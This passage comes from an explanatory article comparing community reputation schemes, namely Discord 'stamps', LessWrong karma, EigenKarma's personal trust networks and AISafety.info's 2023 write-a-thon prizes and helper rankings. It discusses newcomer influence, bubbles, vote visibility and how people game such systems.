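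The share rule also means that the more people a member stamps, the less each stamp is worth. B's single stamp to C was worth 0.352, while each of the four stamps A first gave was worth 0.12, even though A had the higher score. Someone who wants to help a friend does best to stamp only that friend, which is an awkward incentive on a server where members are meant to encourage beginners.

### Why a newcomer starts with nothing

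A newcomer scores zero until someone with standing stamps them, and until then their own stamps add nothing. A thoughtful person who joined yesterday therefore gets the same score at first as a fake account. Once someone with standing stamps the newcomer, the newcomer's earlier stamps also count, because the calculation covers all the votes together.

Oliver Habryka, who rebuilt LessWrong with colleagues in 2017, experimented with a PageRank-like system for the site. In comments quoted in *Improving on the Karma System*, he describes two problems with it. Voting is a very easy way for new users to begin taking part, but it loses much of its value if their votes don't count. He also worried that scores would keep changing without any vote the user could see. On the invented server, B and C both lost standing this way when A stamped D, although nobody had taken a stamp away from them. Habryka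 still thought such a system would probably filter content better.

The 2021 proposal would give newcomers another way to earn influence. Users would rate posts out of five stars, and moderators would carefully rate a small sample. A user's ratings would gain or lose weight depending on how closely they matched the moderators'. Newcomers would start with no weight but could earn some by judging well, without waiting for an established member to notice them. This would take a lot of moderators' time, which a volunteer server might not have.

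Unlike stamps, that proposal also keeps writing and judging separate. People who received stamps for contributing gained more say over other people's contributions. But a good explainer may be a poor judge of somebody else's explanation, though the two abilities probably go together to some extent.

### EigenKarma: a different score for each viewer

In February 2023, volunteers at Alignment Ecosystem Development had a prototype that extended weighted voting. *EigenKarma* (2023) describes it as a karma system with no overall score. Each user has a personal network of trust, built from their own upvotes. If you upvote someone, you trust them a little, and you also trust the people they upvote, but not as much. The karma shown next to a stranger's name is what people in your network have given them. Superlinear Prizes, Apart Research and a few other communities were trying it out through a Discord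 bot or a website.

The difference is visible in the invented server if each viewer replaces R as the starting person. When A is the starting person, B scores 0.4 and C scores 0.72, while R scores zero because nobody has stamped R. When D is the starting person, E scores 0.8 and everyone else scores zero. D and E can inflate each other's scores as much as they like without changing the scores seen by anyone who hasn't chosen to trust one of them.

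EigenKarma may be a descendant of stamps, but this is only a guess. *EigenKarma* refers interested readers to plex, the community manager at AI Safety Info, and the write-a-thon's instructions suggested that participants meet in an online room named after Alignment Ecosystem Development. According to one reply on behalf of the project, EigenKarma evolved from a system with a single overall score, and according to another, a "sister version" was running on at least one Discord server. Neither reply mentions stamps or Miles's server.

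#### The objections, and which of them apply to stamps

Many readers of *EigenKarma* on LessWrong worried about bubbles. If people upvote what they agree with, and their upvotes decide what they see, they will see more and more of what they already believe. Henrik Karlsson, answering for the project, guessed that EigenKarma would reduce some of the incentives behind tribal behaviour on Twitter. He also doubted that bubbles were a massive problem for communities likely to adopt it, but he held that view loosely and invited criticism.

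Stamps avoid that problem because a single score gives everyone the same result, but they risk groupthink around whoever the starting person trusts. A member who disagrees with the established group might write excellent replies and never gain voting weight. That would be a serious fault in a forum for open debate. It matters less for replies from Miles's channel, where it is reasonable for people he trusts to make the final decision, though they could still miss a mistake they all share.

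Protecting against crowds also makes established members gatekeepers. The EigenKarma team suggested that a forum could show everyone the view from its moderators' network, which would stop a sudden influx of people from changing its culture overnight. That is close to having a fixed starting person, and newcomers would depend on established members for influence, as they do with stamps. Whether this is fair depends on how readily established members stamp new people, and there are no published figures on that for Miles's server.

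Personal scores can also expose how people vote. Someone could open a new account, upvote one person, and see the community much as that person sees it, including whom they trust. Karlsson acknowledged that people could already see each other's upvotes on EigenKarma's Discord bot. An overall score does not reveal one member's votes in this way, but stamps were still visible because Discord shows who reacted to a message. A beginner might feel pressure to stamp a reply that everyone senior had already stamped, and a visible count can itself attract more votes.

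One reader pointed out that trusting someone's mathematics doesn't mean trusting their religion, and that a single measure of trust mixes the two. This objection applies fully to stamps, because a stamp for helpful feedback on Miles's server might have added weight to a member's vote on a technical reply. The EigenKarma developers were trying out upvotes with different "flavors", such as one for software skill and another for research, but hadn't decided whether this was too complicated.

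Another reader noticed that the method favours people who post a lot. You might upvote 20 of one person's 200 posts and all five posts by someone you trust much more. Under the share rule, the first person would get four times as much of your standing as the second. A commenter suggested limiting how many upvotes from one user to another count, and such a limit would be easy to add to stamps too.

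Someone also warned that people will start to game karma once it matters enough. The reply on the project's behalf was that gaming may do no harm, because anyone who wants more of your trust has to do things you find valuable. That is too optimistic for a system where one member's standing can raise that of a whole group. People were probably most tempted to game stamps in early 2023, when stamps could help somebody win three months of paid work. The organisers also read candidates' writing, which would have limited how much stamps could help anyone.

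### Prizes and lists of helpers

A few months later, AISafety.info's instructions for the June 2023 write-a-thon didn't mention stamps. Besides the $200 random prize, the organisers offered $1,000, $600, $300 and $100 for the four best entries. An entry was everything a participant had submitted as main author, and nobody could win more than one prize. The organisers planned to consider both these documents and what other main authors said about who had been helpful, but they were still unsure about that part of the plan.

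The submission form collected those opinions by having each main author list, in order, the people who had helped most in editing their articles. Participants were told to keep track of this as they worked. Fellowship applicants also listed, in order, the people they would most like to work with. More articles improved an application, but someone who had been useful to others could apply with one article or even none. It is less clear whether someone who only helped could win a prize, because the tentative rule started with the documents a participant had written.

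The lists could credit work that stamps would miss. A stamp goes on a Discord message, so a volunteer who spent an afternoon fixing an article through Google Doc comments might have nothing to stamp, but the article's author would know what that volunteer had done. An author who ranks helpers also has to choose between them, whereas a member can stamp every pleasant message. And a first-time author would need no standing to name a helper, because the instructions didn't give more weight to experienced authors' lists.

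A stamp, on the other hand, takes a second to give and doesn't depend on anyone finishing an article. Someone who helped a beginner with a draft that was never submitted could still collect stamps for it, but wouldn't appear on any author's list unless that beginner submitted something else. Stamps also built up over time, so they suited people who kept coming back, while the cash prizes rewarded what a person could write in three days. The random prize gave a beginner with little chance of beating experienced writers a reason to submit a serious attempt.

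Two authors could have agreed to rank each other first, much as D and E traded stamps, and a ranked list has no formula to cancel that out. But the organisers were choosing the winners themselves, so they could compare the lists with the documents and ignore any praise that looked like a trade.
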